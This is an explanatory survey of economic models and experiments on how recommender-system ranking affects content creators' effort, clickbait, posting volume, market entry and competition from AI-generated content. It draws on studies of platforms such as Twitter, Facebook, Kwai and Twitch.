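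This result is a weak argument for random feeds on real platforms. All the videos in the model are on the same topic, so a random choice never shows a travel fan a video about sports. On a platform with millions of posts, most random picks would be in the wrong language or on a subject the user doesn't care about, and α would probably be negative. The result is better read as a warning that competition for engagement can use up the benefit users would get from ordinary posts by people who aren't competing.

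### Users with different tolerances

A platform that cares only about engagement might accept all this, since creators' tricks raise engagement. In the table, engagement averages 2.33 under engagement ranking when tricks take no effort, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. Immorlica and colleagues proved that engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking when all users have the same tolerance. Engagement ranking can produce less when tolerances differ.

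Suppose adding tricks takes no effort and α is still 1. Half the users reject any video with tricks, and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. A creator can no longer please everyone with the same amount of tricks. In equilibrium, each of two creators makes a video without tricks half the time, with quality anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The rest of the time, they make a video for the tolerant users, with quality from 0 to 0.25 and as many tricks as those users will accept.

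| | Engagement ranking | Quality ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality watched | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Average engagement | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Creators invest less in quality when some users tolerate tricks and others don't. A video full of tricks can win only the tolerant half of users, and a clean one loses that half whenever the rival uses tricks. A quarter of the time, both creators use tricks and the strict users have nothing to watch. Average quality would be 0.67 if all users were tolerant or all were strict. Free tricks therefore don't guarantee good content, and the case for publishing the ranking formula is weaker when users differ.

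In this example, the videos with tricks have half the average quality of the clean ones but much higher engagement. The model can therefore produce the negative relation between engagement and quality that platform staff reported. But tricks and quality then no longer rise together across the whole platform, and the Twitter test was meant to support the claim that they do.

### When effort is rewarded late

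Platforms learn how to rank videos from users' reactions, although the discussion so far has assumed they can rank each one correctly before anyone watches it. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* that if a platform learns too slowly, creators have little reason to make an effort.

In their model, P creators make new content in every round. The platform chooses a creator for the arriving user before it has seen that round's content, so it relies on each creator's record. Let Sⱼ be the sum of the matches between this user and everything creator j has made so far. The platform picks creator j with probability

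(1 − ε) exp(ηSⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ηSₖ) + ε/P.

This is softmax ranking applied to past records, with a small share ε of random exploration. The learning rate η sets how strongly the record affects the choice. Standard algorithms of this type do nearly as well in the long run as always choosing the best single creator. They do this by keeping η small, often in proportion to 1/√t in round t, so that a few lucky or unlucky rounds have little effect on the choice.

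A creator who makes content of quality p pays pᵇ now. The content adds at most p to the creator's record, which raises the chance of being chosen in each later round by at most (1 − ε)ηp. Creators value a reward in the next round at δ times its present value, where δ is less than 1, so over a long future the total gain is at most (1 − ε)ηp × δ/(1 − δ). A creator won't pay more than that, so in equilibrium

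p ≤ [(1 − ε)η × δ/(1 − δ)]^(1/(b − 1)).

With b = 2, δ = 0.9 and almost no exploration, this limit is 0.9 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million. User welfare has the same limit because a match can't exceed the quality of the content. If the platform observes only how users react to what it shows them, the guaranteed decline is slower, but effort still tends to zero.

*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, a 2025 paper, argues that new creators decide how much to invest before the platform knows anything about them, so they need to see the reward for quality when they make that decision.

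### Removing creators who fall short

Hu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate as a remedy can leave creators without a stable set of choices. They instead propose that the platform keep its slow-learning algorithm but permanently stop recommending any creator whose content falls below a minimum quality of just under (δ/P)^(1/b).

With ten creators, b = 2 and δ = 0.9, the standard is 0.3. Meeting it takes effort worth 0.09 per round, and each creator expects 0.1 in exposure, for a net gain of 0.01. A creator who stops trying saves 0.09 now but loses that gain in every later round, which is worth 0.01 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.09 today. The two are equal, so a standard slightly below 0.3 is the highest that all ten creators will meet. They meet it in every round except the last, when the platform can no longer punish them.

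To set this standard, the platform needs to know how patient its creators are, because it will lose some of them if it overestimates their patience. If δ were 0.8, the lost profit would be worth only 0.04, and some creators would accept removal. Once two had gone, the remaining eight would have enough exposure to make the effort worthwhile.

A common standard also weakens as the number of creators grows, because each has a smaller audience to lose. Hu and colleagues' more advanced algorithm gives each creator a personal standard for both topic and quality, and sends each user to the creator whose standard suits her best. Suppose two equal groups of users have tastes at right angles, and there are ten creators, with b = 4 and δ = 0.9. Average user welfare is 0.39 if all ten creators have to meet the same standard halfway between the two tastes, and 0.82 if each group has one specialist. But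 the other eight creators then have no audience, and in Huttenlocher and colleagues' model they would leave.

Hu and colleagues prove these results for a platform that observes the quality of everything creators make. If its measurements were noisy, permanent removal would also exclude creators who had made a real effort but been unlucky. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that platforms may know something about a new post before they recommend it, as X does when it scores each post. Slow learning should matter most where creators' reputations determine who gets seen, as when a platform recommends whole channels.

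### Winner takes all, or anything but the worst?

Even if the platform could judge quality perfectly and instantly, it would have to decide how much more exposure to give the best content than the rest. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) models this decision as the design of a contest. Each of n creators makes one item of quality q at a cost of qᵇ, and earns 1 if the platform shows it. All users agree on which items are better. The platform can show the best item every time, or it can pick at random from all the items except the worst.

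Under both rules, the creator of the worst item gets nothing, and creators compete until their expected exposure only just matches what they spend. Since there is one place to fill, their total spending averages 1. The rules differ in how evenly they spread this spending. If the best item gets all the exposure, most creators spend very little and occasionally one spends nearly 1. If all but the worst of the n creators share the exposure, nobody spends more than 1/(n − 1).

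The shape of the cost curve determines which rule produces the higher average quality. When b is greater than 1, each further improvement costs more than the one before, so a fixed budget produces the most quality when creators spread it evenly. When b is less than 1, each further improvement costs less, so concentrating the budget produces more quality. When b = 1, the distribution makes no difference. For five creators, the equilibrium averages are as follows.

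| Cost exponent b | All items: best only | All items: any but the worst | Items shown: best only | Items shown: any but the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

When b = 2, the catalogue has higher average quality under the softer rule than under winner-takes-all, and the advantage grows with the number of creators. With 100 creators, the average is 0.10 under the softer rule and 0.02 under winner-takes-all. Golrezaei and colleagues proved, however, that the quality of what the platform shows users is highest under winner-takes-all for every value of b. With 100 creators and b = 2, users see an average quality of 0.67 under winner-takes-all and 0.10 under the softer rule.

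The case for softer prizes therefore depends on whether the rest of the catalogue matters. In this model it doesn't matter to users, because each sees only one item and they all want the same thing. It would matter more to people who browse or search, or who prefer a different kind of video from the overall winner. If a platform values both averages, the best rule gives no exposure to the worst item, equal exposure to everything in the middle, and possibly a bonus to the best item. The size of that bonus depends on the unknown exponent b.

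Softer prizes also spread the audience more evenly, which should help creators who need a minimum number of viewers. But they don't raise the average creator's profit, since expected profit is zero under both rules.

### If the score includes dislikes and surveys

Signals such as X's penalties for posts it predicts users will report and Facebook's surveys can completely change the results about clickbait, but only if the platform gives them enough weight.

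Take the example with α = 1 and t = 1 again, and suppose that a perfect survey reveals each user's benefit. The platform ranks by engagement plus s times this benefit. A unit of quality now adds 1 + s to the score and a unit of tricks adds 1 − s. Tricks are still the cheaper way to raise the score if

s < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

When γ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.67. Below it, the survey changes nothing, because creators still add tricks until users are about to leave. Every video with any quality in it then gives users a benefit of zero, so the survey results are the same for all of these videos. Above the threshold, tricks disappear and the user's benefit jumps from 0.01 to 1.67. The threshold is lower when tricks take more effort, falling to 0.33 when γ = 0.5. A policy that makes tricks harder reduces quality when used alone, but it can work well with a survey. Creators and users vary on a real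 platform, so the change would probably be more gradual.

All three results about tricks apply only below this threshold, where better videos contain more tricks, quality falls as tricks take more effort, and random recommendations serve users better. They don't apply above it because creators there use no tricks.

Platforms' actual signals are much weaker than a perfect survey. One platform told the workshop that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers, and a Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when Facebook added a model that predicted dislikes, ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) offers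 some theoretical support for measuring what happens after a click. In its model, creators choose how clickable to be. Algorithms that ignore creators' incentives generally do badly, but one designed to account for them does well in every equilibrium.

Cunningham and colleagues also report two long experiments in which using quality signals lowered engagement at first but raised it later. Facebook removed many of its quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users viewed about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. A test that lasts only a week or two, as most do, could lead a company to reject such a change.

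These experiments measure how users respond, but not how creators do. Users in both groups chose from the same supply of posts, so any improvement in what creators made would have reached both groups and cancelled out. If creators also cut back on clickbait, the true benefit was larger than measured.

Ranking by survey answers also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, mostly because fewer came from the other political side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with a larger pool might find civil tweets from both sides. But creators who learned that the ranking followed survey answers could have a new reason to flatter their own side.

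Better signals of quality don't solve the problem of slow learning, which depends on when the platform rewards quality. Surveys could lengthen the delay, because platforms ask about only a small fraction of the posts they show and so take longer to collect enough answers to judge any one creator.

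## How much do creators post, and who enters?

A creator who has settled on a topic and a standard of quality still has to decide how often to post. In the 2024 model by Yao and colleagues, four of whom worked at Meta, this is the only decision creators make. If creator i posts xᵢ items in a week, the payoff is

Σⱼ [ xᵢ exp(βⱼwᵢⱼ) / Σₖ xₖ exp(βⱼwₖⱼ) ] − cᵢ(xᵢ).

Here wᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, measures how well creator i's content suits user j, βⱼ is the sharpness of the ranking for that user, and cᵢ is the cost of posting. Each user has one unit of attention. The fraction is softmax ranking with every post counted separately.

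Yao and colleagues prove that, for a single user, the posts the user sees always match them better on average as β rises, but the total number of posts falls once β passes some point.

### An example with one user

Suppose one user has a choice of two creators, with match scores of 1 and 0, and every post costs 0.1. In equilibrium both creators post the same amount,

x = e^β / (0.1 (1 + e^β)²).

The user's satisfaction is the average score of what she sees, which here equals the better creator's share of her attention.

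| Sharpness β | Posts by each creator | Total posts | User's satisfaction | Better match's profit | Worse match's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.0003 |

At β = 0 the platform ignores the user's taste, so creators can get more attention only by posting more. Both do, and their efforts cancel out. At β = 4, neither creator has much reason to post again. The better match already has almost all of the user's attention, so another post would mostly take views from their own earlier ones. The other creator would need 55 posts to equal the weight of one by the better match.

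A creator with a share s of the user's attention spends s(1 − s) on posting, which is highest when the two creators' shares are equal. Total output can therefore rise before it falls as β increases. If the better match's posts cost 0.2 instead of 0.1, total output rises from 3.3 at β = 0 to 3.75 at β = 0.7, because a little sharpness offsets the higher cost and evens out the shares. By β = 2, it falls to 2.5.

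In the model, a large audience alone does not encourage anyone to post. As β rises from 0 to 4, the better match's audience almost doubles, but their output falls by 93%. Real creators may behave differently. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment in which creators made more videos after a platform boosted their exposure.

### Is more content better?

Yao and colleagues simulated platforms with 1,000 users and 200 creators, once with invented tastes and once with tastes estimated from MovieLens ratings. Sharper ranking again raised satisfaction and lowered output. They then searched for the sharpness, β, that maximised welfare, defined as total satisfaction plus half the number of posts. The search started from β = 100 for every user, which is almost top-1 ranking, and raised welfare by more than 20% in both simulations. Choosing β separately for each user worked slightly better than using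 one value for all. Users who liked many creators about equally got more exploration, because a less than perfect match reduces their satisfaction only a little, and picky users got less.

The 20% figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how much each post counts, and the model doesn't establish the right weight. Lowering a common β makes users' matches worse, so the whole gain comes from additional posts, which the measure counts as a benefit by definition. In the two-creator example, the measure is 3.0 at β = 0, 1.9 at β = 2 and 1.2 at β = 4, so the best feed would ignore the user's taste. If each post counts for 0.1 instead of 0.5, the values are 1.00, 1.09 and 1.02, and β = 2 is best.

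Yao and colleagues include volume because users need fresh material and because their measure of satisfaction wouldn't change if every creator posted half as much. Their reasoning is fair for a small platform or a neglected topic, but less so for a platform as large as TikTok. Book publishing offers a rough comparison. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, report that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025 as language models spread. Average ratings and usage got worse, but more books found at least a modest readership. Readers gained modestly from the books that contained AI text, though far less than the number of new titles would suggest.

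### Can a newcomer break in?

The posting model starts with a fixed set of creators. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, examine whether anyone else would benefit from joining. In their model, creators choose a quality between 0 and 1 and compete for a fixed total reward.

In one of their examples, three creators compete for two prizes of 0.5. The creator with the lowest quality gets nothing, and making an item of quality q costs q. In equilibrium, each creator picks a quality at random between 0 and 0.5 and expects to earn exactly what the item costs to make. An incumbent's item of quality 0.25, for instance, earns 0.25 on average. If a fourth creator considers joining and there are still only two prizes, the newcomer faces three rivals instead of two, so the same item would earn only about 0.10. The newcomer can at best break even, either by matching the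 top quality of 0.5 or by spending nothing.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of incumbents with the same costs, as long as the newcomer's arrival doesn't raise any prize and last place still gets no reward. They consider the barrier useful because, with a fixed total reward, each new creator would leave everyone with less to put into quality, and average quality would eventually approach zero.

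The barrier only stops people who know their chances of success and care about profit. Many new creators don't know how well they will do until they try, and many don't post for money.

If the platform instead divides the reward in proportion to quality, entry depends on the cost of producing the first small amount of quality. If two incumbents each have a cost of q²/2 for quality q, they both settle at a quality of 0.5, and a newcomer's first small amount of quality earns reward at a rate of 1 per unit. Zhu and colleagues add a third creator with a cost of q²/2 + 4q, who stays out because their cost starts at 4 per unit. Anyone whose initial cost is below 1 per unit would join, however steeply their costs rose after that, so this rule makes entry easiest for people who can make poor content at low cost.

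The same test applies to the posting model, with posts in place of quality, and shows that sharp ranking can keep creators from entering. Suppose two creators both have a match score of 1, a third has a score of 0, and each post costs 0.1. On their own, the first two post 2.5 items each, whatever the sharpness. At β = 0, the third creator's first post earns attention at a rate of 0.2, twice its cost, so they join. Total output rises from 5 to 6.7, but the user's satisfaction falls from 1 to 0.67. Once β is above 0.7, the first post no longer covers its cost and the third creator never starts. Here sharper ranking lowers output only by keeping out content the user didn't want.

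### Entry fees

Zhu and colleagues also consider charging creators an entry fee and adding the money to the prizes. In the three-creator market, a fee of 0.5 per creator raises 1.5, which lets the platform change the prizes from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. After subtracting the fee, the winner gets 1 and the others get nothing. The expected quality of the best item rises from 0.45 to 0.6.

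This fee doesn't keep anyone out, because even the loser gets it back. It turns two equal prizes into a winner-takes-all contest, which Golrezaei and colleagues also found best for the quality of what users see. A platform that controlled all the rewards could do this without a fee, by cutting the lower prizes. Zhu and colleagues consider platforms that can't do so because advertisers and sponsors provide some of the rewards.

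Under proportional rewards, a fee drives creators out, starting with those who make the worst content. Zhu and colleagues simulated 30 creators, where creator i's cost of making content of quality q is i × q². Creator 30 gets about 0.9% of the total reward and keeps half of that as profit, so a fee of 0.5% of the total is enough to exclude them. Total quality fell with every increase in the fee. Measures that give more weight to the best items rose at first, then fell as too many creators left.

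These results assume that the platform can measure quality accurately, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. On a real platform, a fee would also fall heavily on hobbyists, even those who make good work, because they have no revenue to pay it from.

### Rivals who produce for almost nothing

Generative AI has made some content nearly free to produce. *Measured from the feed* (2026) uses counts published by AI video services to estimate that people generate at least 6.2 billion videos a year with these services, including 3.8 billion with Grok Imagine. The total is about half the number of videos TikTok receives, although many generated videos are never posted.

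The posting model shows roughly how such a rival affects a human creator. Suppose the human has a match score of 1 and a cost per post of 0.1, as before, while an AI producer has a score of 0 and a cost per post of 0.001.

| Sharpness β | Human's share of attention | Human's posts | AI producer's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.6 | 64 |
| 4 | 35% | 2.3 | 228 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.6 | 159 |
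| 8 | 97% | 0.3 | 31 |

When costs were equal, softer ranking encouraged both creators to post. When the AI producer's costs are a hundredth of the human's, softer ranking lets the AI producer take over the feed, and the human almost stops posting. The number of posts peaks near β = 4.6, where the AI producer supplies 250 items that the user doesn't want, yet the welfare measure counts each one as a benefit. This is a serious objection to using softer ranking to encourage output on a platform full of AI content.

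The human keeps more than half of the attention if β times the gap in match scores exceeds the natural logarithm of the cost ratio, which is 4.6 for a hundredfold difference in cost. If the AI producer's score were 0.8 instead of 0, β would have to exceed 23. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) also models the possibility that AI content suits users better than human work. In that case, sharper ranking adds to the AI producer's cost advantage.

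A small charge per post would affect the AI producer far more than the human. A charge of 0.01 raises the human's cost by a tenth but multiplies the AI producer's by 11. At β = 4, it would raise the human's share of attention from 35% to 85% and cut the AI producer's output from 228 items to 12. X's ranking discount on repeat posts by the same creator would help too, but a producer can get around it with many accounts. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year.

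### When human creators survive

Several models lead to a more hopeful conclusion because they assume that AI needs human work to learn from. *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) gives the simplest argument. If every creator used AI, it would have no human work to learn from and they would all earn nothing, so some creators must work without it in equilibrium. The share who do rises with the value of human content and falls as AI performs better.

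Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, model how AI affects the output of human creators who compete for attention. In a simple case, total attention is fixed and a single AI producer makes α units of content for every unit that humans make, so it gets α/(1 + α) of the attention. If human creators have a constant cost per unit, their total output falls by half when α = 1 and by nine tenths when α = 9. They also prove that in large markets, total human output stays within a range whose lower end is 1/(2α + 2) of its upper end. They describe this as symbiosis, but the guarantee is weak for a powerful AI, since the lower end is a twentieth of the upper when α = 9.

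The results change when every creator can switch to AI at no cost. Suppose 100 creators have the same constant cost per unit, and each AI user produces 1% as much as all the human creators together. In equilibrium, at most ten creators keep making their own content, and AI users get almost half of the attention. With 1,000 creators, still at most ten make their own content, and AI users get 91% of the attention. Yao and colleagues prove that if creators compete on a single topic and AI learns well enough from human work, there is always an equilibrium in which the creators who switch are those with the highest costs. When the number of creators grows much faster than the available attention, nearly all of them use AI.

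In the paper's simulations, a stronger AI reduced the total output and profit of human creators, but the average for those who remained rose and sometimes exceeded the average for AI users. When creators could choose among topics, a strong enough AI pushed them from popular topics towards niche ones, where it had less human work to learn from.

There may also be no stable outcome. Yao and colleagues construct a case in which one of two creators adopts AI and the other responds by making less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first creator goes back to working by hand, which gives the other a reason to adopt AI, and the cycle starts again. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) finds that winner-takes-all and proportional rewards can both fail to produce an equilibrium when AI tools let creators build on one another's work. Creators may then put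 in less effort and rely on everyone else's.

All of this protection for human creators depends on AI getting worse when they stop working. A model trained on millions of cooking videos keeps what it learned after the cooks stop posting. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) addresses this by assuming that human content loses value for AI as it ages, so human work can become valuable again after a decline. The protection should therefore be stronger for sports news, which dates quickly, than for cooking.

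### Gaps that AI leaves

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, drops the assumption that AI depends on current human work, which makes a platform with only AI content possible. Creators in this model can either make exactly what they have in mind, at a cost, or get a random item from an AI for free. The items are all variations on one topic, such as pictures of a dog with a tennis ball that differ in breed and pose, because anyone can choose the topic with a prompt.

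Suppose users are evenly divided between two styles, but the AI mostly produces the first. A post's revenue is the square root of the ratio of demand to supply for its style, and making a post by hand costs 1, which is what a post earns when supply matches demand. If everyone uses AI and about 14% of its output is in the second style, a post in that style earns 1.9 and the average AI post earns 0.9. The difference is just enough to cover the cost of making a second-style post by hand. Some people will do so if the second style's share of AI output is below this level, but nobody will if it is above.

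At that point, total engagement is about 8% below what it would be if supply matched demand. An AI that follows users' tastes more closely leaves less room for human creators, but users are also harmed less when those creators leave. Chaimanowong proposes a bonus for any post whose revenue exceeds a threshold. Scarce styles earn more per post, so the bonus would encourage people to make them without AI, and the platform wouldn't need to detect AI content.

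### Evidence from books

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for this kind of displacement in 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They used software to detect AI text and matched the books to daily sales data. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12% of sales. But their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

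The number of titles that sold in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold. These figures probably overstate the fall in revenue per title, because the sample starts with books released in January 2023 and accumulates older titles, which usually sell less than new ones. A fairer comparison uses sales up to 90 days after release for books released in 2023 and in 2025. By this measure, revenue per title among books with no AI text fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common.

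Competition from easily produced work for a limited audience would produce this pattern, but the study is observational, and the people who published without AI in 2025 may differ from those who did so in 2023. According to Reimers and Waldfogel, authors who were active before language models spread have so far kept up their output of books without AI text despite lower revenue, while releasing more books overall.

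## What do experiments show about how creators respond?

A platform can test how creators respond to attention by sending extra viewers to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with the rest. Published tests find that creators make more when more people see their work, but the average effect is small. There is much less evidence on whether creators change topic or quit.

### Extra viewers for small creators

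*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, reports the most direct test. In 2022, a large short-video platform in Asia randomly split its creators into two groups and gave one group's videos more weight in the ranking. The researchers analysed the results for small creators, those with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99% of creators on the platform. Each group included more than 480,000 small creators, according to CUHK Business School in Hong Kong.

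| Outcome for small creators | Boosted group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Exposure to viewers | +265.65% |
| Videos produced | +5.87% |
| Days with an upload | +2.89% |
| Rate of replying under their own videos | +36.65% |
| Rate of commenting on their own videos | +18.16% |
| Growth in new followers | +289.81% |

The extra videos were no worse than earlier ones, judging by likes, comments and forwards. The boost increased output, as assumed in most of the models, but it took almost four times the exposure to get 6% more videos. If the same percentage increase in exposure always produces the same percentage increase in videos, doubling a small creator's exposure yields about 3% more videos.

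This increase is far smaller than the posting model of Yao and colleagues would predict. In that model, a small creator whose costs rise with the square of output would post about 3.5 times as much if each post carried 3.5 times the weight, which is roughly the boost here. For output to rise by only 5.87%, costs would have to grow with about the 23rd power of output. It seems more likely that most small creators post for reasons that have little to do with view counts, or that they can't easily find time to make more. The effect was larger for small creators who were already more popular, so a minority probably respond strongly even though the average increase is small.

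The experiment doesn't test how creators respond to losing viewers, which matters more for the theory of why creators leave. A hobbyist who barely reacts to an extra hundred views might still quit if nobody watched.

### Likes, encouragement and better titles

Extra viewers also bring likes and replies, which may matter more to creators than the view count. Mummalaneni et al. studied this with the Twitter experiment mentioned earlier, in which most people hardly reacted to extra engagement but some posted much more. The researchers relied on the part of the engagement that came from the random assignment, an approach known as instrumental variables. Comparing people who get many likes with people who get few would be misleading, because people who post often and well get more likes anyway.

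Encouragement from other people also increases how much people post. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) cites a 2016 study by Eckles and colleagues in which peer encouragement on Facebook raised posting by about 0.7%. Hu, Huang and Zhang cite another study in which "social nudges" from users to creators significantly increased video production. These studies changed the feedback creators received without changing the ranking, so they support the idea that attention motivates people but don't measure how a different feed would affect the supply of content.

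One experiment increased creators' audiences without increasing their output. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) describes a platform that gave a random group of creators access to AI-generated video titles. Their videos attracted more viewing, which the paper attributes to more accurate recommendations. But these creators averaged 5.246 videos each during the test, compared with 5.240 in the control group, and both groups waited about 51 hours between videos.

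This doesn't contradict the result for small creators. The reported p-value of 0.66 implies the data are compatible with an increase in output of up to about 0.6%. At the rate Hu, Huang and Zhang found, viewing would have to rise by about 15% to produce an increase that large. The experiment could therefore have missed the effect on output expected from a smaller gain in viewers.

### When users see fewer stars

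Most people who upload videos also watch them, so the feed can affect what they make even if their own audience stays the same. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Platform V, their name for a video platform with more than 380 million daily users.

The experiment ran from 8 to 15 January 2021. Before it began, the platform's managers randomly chose 15% of the most popular 0.3% of creators, measured by followers. For a random tenth of all users, the recommender left out everything these creators made. Another tenth, the control group, got the usual recommendations. Blocking fewer than one creator in 2,000 lowered the average popularity of the creators recommended to the treated users by 25.64%.

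Treated users spent 1.34% less time watching videos and uploaded 2.71% more of their own. Neither their popularity nor the engagement their videos received changed, so a larger audience can't explain the extra uploads. The experiment measures how the creators people watch affect what those people make, not how exposure rewards creators.

There are at least two possible reasons. Watching less leaves people more time to film, and they may feel less outclassed when they see fewer stars. Zeng and colleagues favour an explanation that includes the comparison with stars. They fitted a model in which users divide their time between watching and creating, and creating becomes less appealing as the recommended creators become more popular relative to the user. The model reproduces the experimental results well, but the experiment changed watching time and the comparison together, so the experiment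 alone can't separate their effects.

In either case, a feed that holds people's attention better may leave the same people less inclined to post. The theoretical models leave out this drawback of user-centric ranking because they treat users and creators as separate groups. Whether it is worth showing people fewer stars depends on how much the platform values an additional upload compared with the lost viewing. Zeng and colleagues calculated that it would often be worthwhile for several groups of users.

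In a separate experiment, the platform that worked with Hu, Huang and Zhang applied the same method to small creators, removing half of their videos from the pool available to a random group of viewers. These viewers watched for 0.33% longer on average. Less active viewers watched more, but the most active ones, who account for most of the viewing, watched less, apparently because they like variety.

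The average gain is surprising because if the platform had been showing each person the videos she would watch longest, taking some away could only have reduced her watching time. Either the platform overestimated engagement with small creators' videos, or it was already giving those creators more exposure than its predictions justified. Some platforms give extra exposure deliberately. Kwai, for instance, adds a boost to new videos, according to *Creator-Side Recommender System*, so a new video outranks an old one with the same predictions.

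### When stars leave, or a post goes viral

The evidence on star departures is observational, since platforms are unlikely to remove their stars at random. Hu, Huang and Zhang describe a study of Twitch by Qian and Xie (2022), who found that when a star streamer leaves, viewers watch less, and the remaining streamers provide less content and put in less effort. These effects last for several months. In a similar study, Foerderer and colleagues (2023) estimated that other creators cut their contributions by 16.7% to 20.4% after a star left. Creators with larger followings or more varied content cut back less.

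This is compatible with the experiment on Platform V, where people posted more when stars were hidden from them. Those stars were still on the platform for everyone else, and the treated users' own audiences did not shrink. When a star leaves Twitch, some viewers apparently leave too, and smaller streamers lose people who might have watched them next. A star can therefore discourage other creators by comparison and still bring in the audience they depend on.

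The Twitch result is the best evidence so far that losses spread as they do in Huttenlocher and colleagues' model, where one creator's departure causes other creators to lose viewers. However, Foerderer and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from creators who made less, and to a lesser extent from creators who left. This fits the gradual models of departure better than the sharp threshold. It also makes a complete collapse less likely, because a creator who posts half as often still gives users something to watch.

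Stars don't leave at random, which limits what we can conclude from these studies. If a star leaves because a rival site offered a better contract, the timing may have little to do with the creators who stay. But if the site is already in decline, the star and the smaller creators may all be reacting to the same problem.

Srinivasan found that people more than double their posting rate for a month after a post goes viral, a far larger effect than any in the experiments. At the rate implied by the small-creator experiment, exposure would have to increase several million-fold to double a creator's output. Part of the gap may be because a written post on Reddit is much easier to make than a video, or because a sudden hit motivates people more than a steady rise in views. People who are posting a lot also have more chances to go viral, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The experiments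 are the better guide to what a modest change in ranking would do, though the viral posts suggest how strongly people can respond to sudden attention.

### The control group is affected too

Users have limited time, so when a platform sends viewers to one creator, it takes most of them from other creators. In an experiment, some of those other creators are in the control group. Statisticians call this interference, and it can make the results very misleading.

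Suppose 200 creators each get 100 views a week. Each makes 10 videos, plus one for every 50 views, so each starts by making 12. The platform then boosts half the creators, taking all their extra views from the other half.

| | Views per creator | Videos per creator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 12 |
| During the test: boosted group | 150 | 13 |
| During the test: control group | 50 | 11 |
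| After the platform boosts everyone | 100 | 12 |

The boosted group makes 18% more videos than the control group. But if the platform extends the boost to everyone, output returns to its level before the test, because no creator has an advantage over the others.

A test can even show a gain in views from a change that would lower views if every creator had it. Suppose a flashy new format takes viewers from creators who don't have it but leaves users slightly bored. During the test, creators with the format might have 120 views each and the others 70. Once everybody has it, they might all have 90, fewer than they started with.

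How much this affects the small-creator experiment depends on where the extra views came from. If they came mostly from stars, who receive a disproportionate share of the traffic, the control group lost little. If they came from other small creators, the control group had less exposure than usual, and the boost would have less effect if the platform gave it to everyone. The relation between exposure and output is more reliable than the figure for either one alone, since both figures compare the same two groups.

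Tests on Instagram provide some evidence of this competition. Yao and colleagues report that when Instagram's recommender sends more traffic to a group of creators, more of them are active each day and they post more. However, sending more traffic to popular creators often reduces engagement among less prominent ones. The paper gives no effect sizes or details of the tests because of a non-disclosure agreement, so readers cannot check these findings. It also reports a positive correlation between views and output, but this is weaker evidence because creators who post more have more videos for people to view.

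### Designs that reduce interference

Testing a new ranking on only some users can't show how creators respond, because both groups of users see the same creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* explains that Kwai, which has over 10 million creators, therefore assigns separate sets of creators to the treatment and control groups.

A stricter design splits users as well as creators, so that one group of users sees only treated creators and the other sees only untreated ones. Each group then works like a separate small platform. This prevents treated and untreated creators from competing for the same users, which can still happen when only the creators are separated. The drawback is that each user has fewer creators to choose from. This would hardly matter to football fans on Kwai, where creators upload more than four million videos a day, but it could matter a lot to people with rare interests.

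A platform can also randomise whole communities, for instance by changing the ranking for pottery videos but not for birdwatching videos. If few people watch both, the two sets of creators hardly compete for viewers. But a test with half a million creators in 100 communities has only 100 independent units, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

A platform that only wants to learn how an individual creator responds to more exposure can boost very few creators. If all creators started with equal audiences, increasing the exposure of 1% of them by 266% would reduce the others' views by about 2.7%. The control group's views would stay close to normal, but the platform still couldn't use the result to predict what would happen if every creator got the boost.

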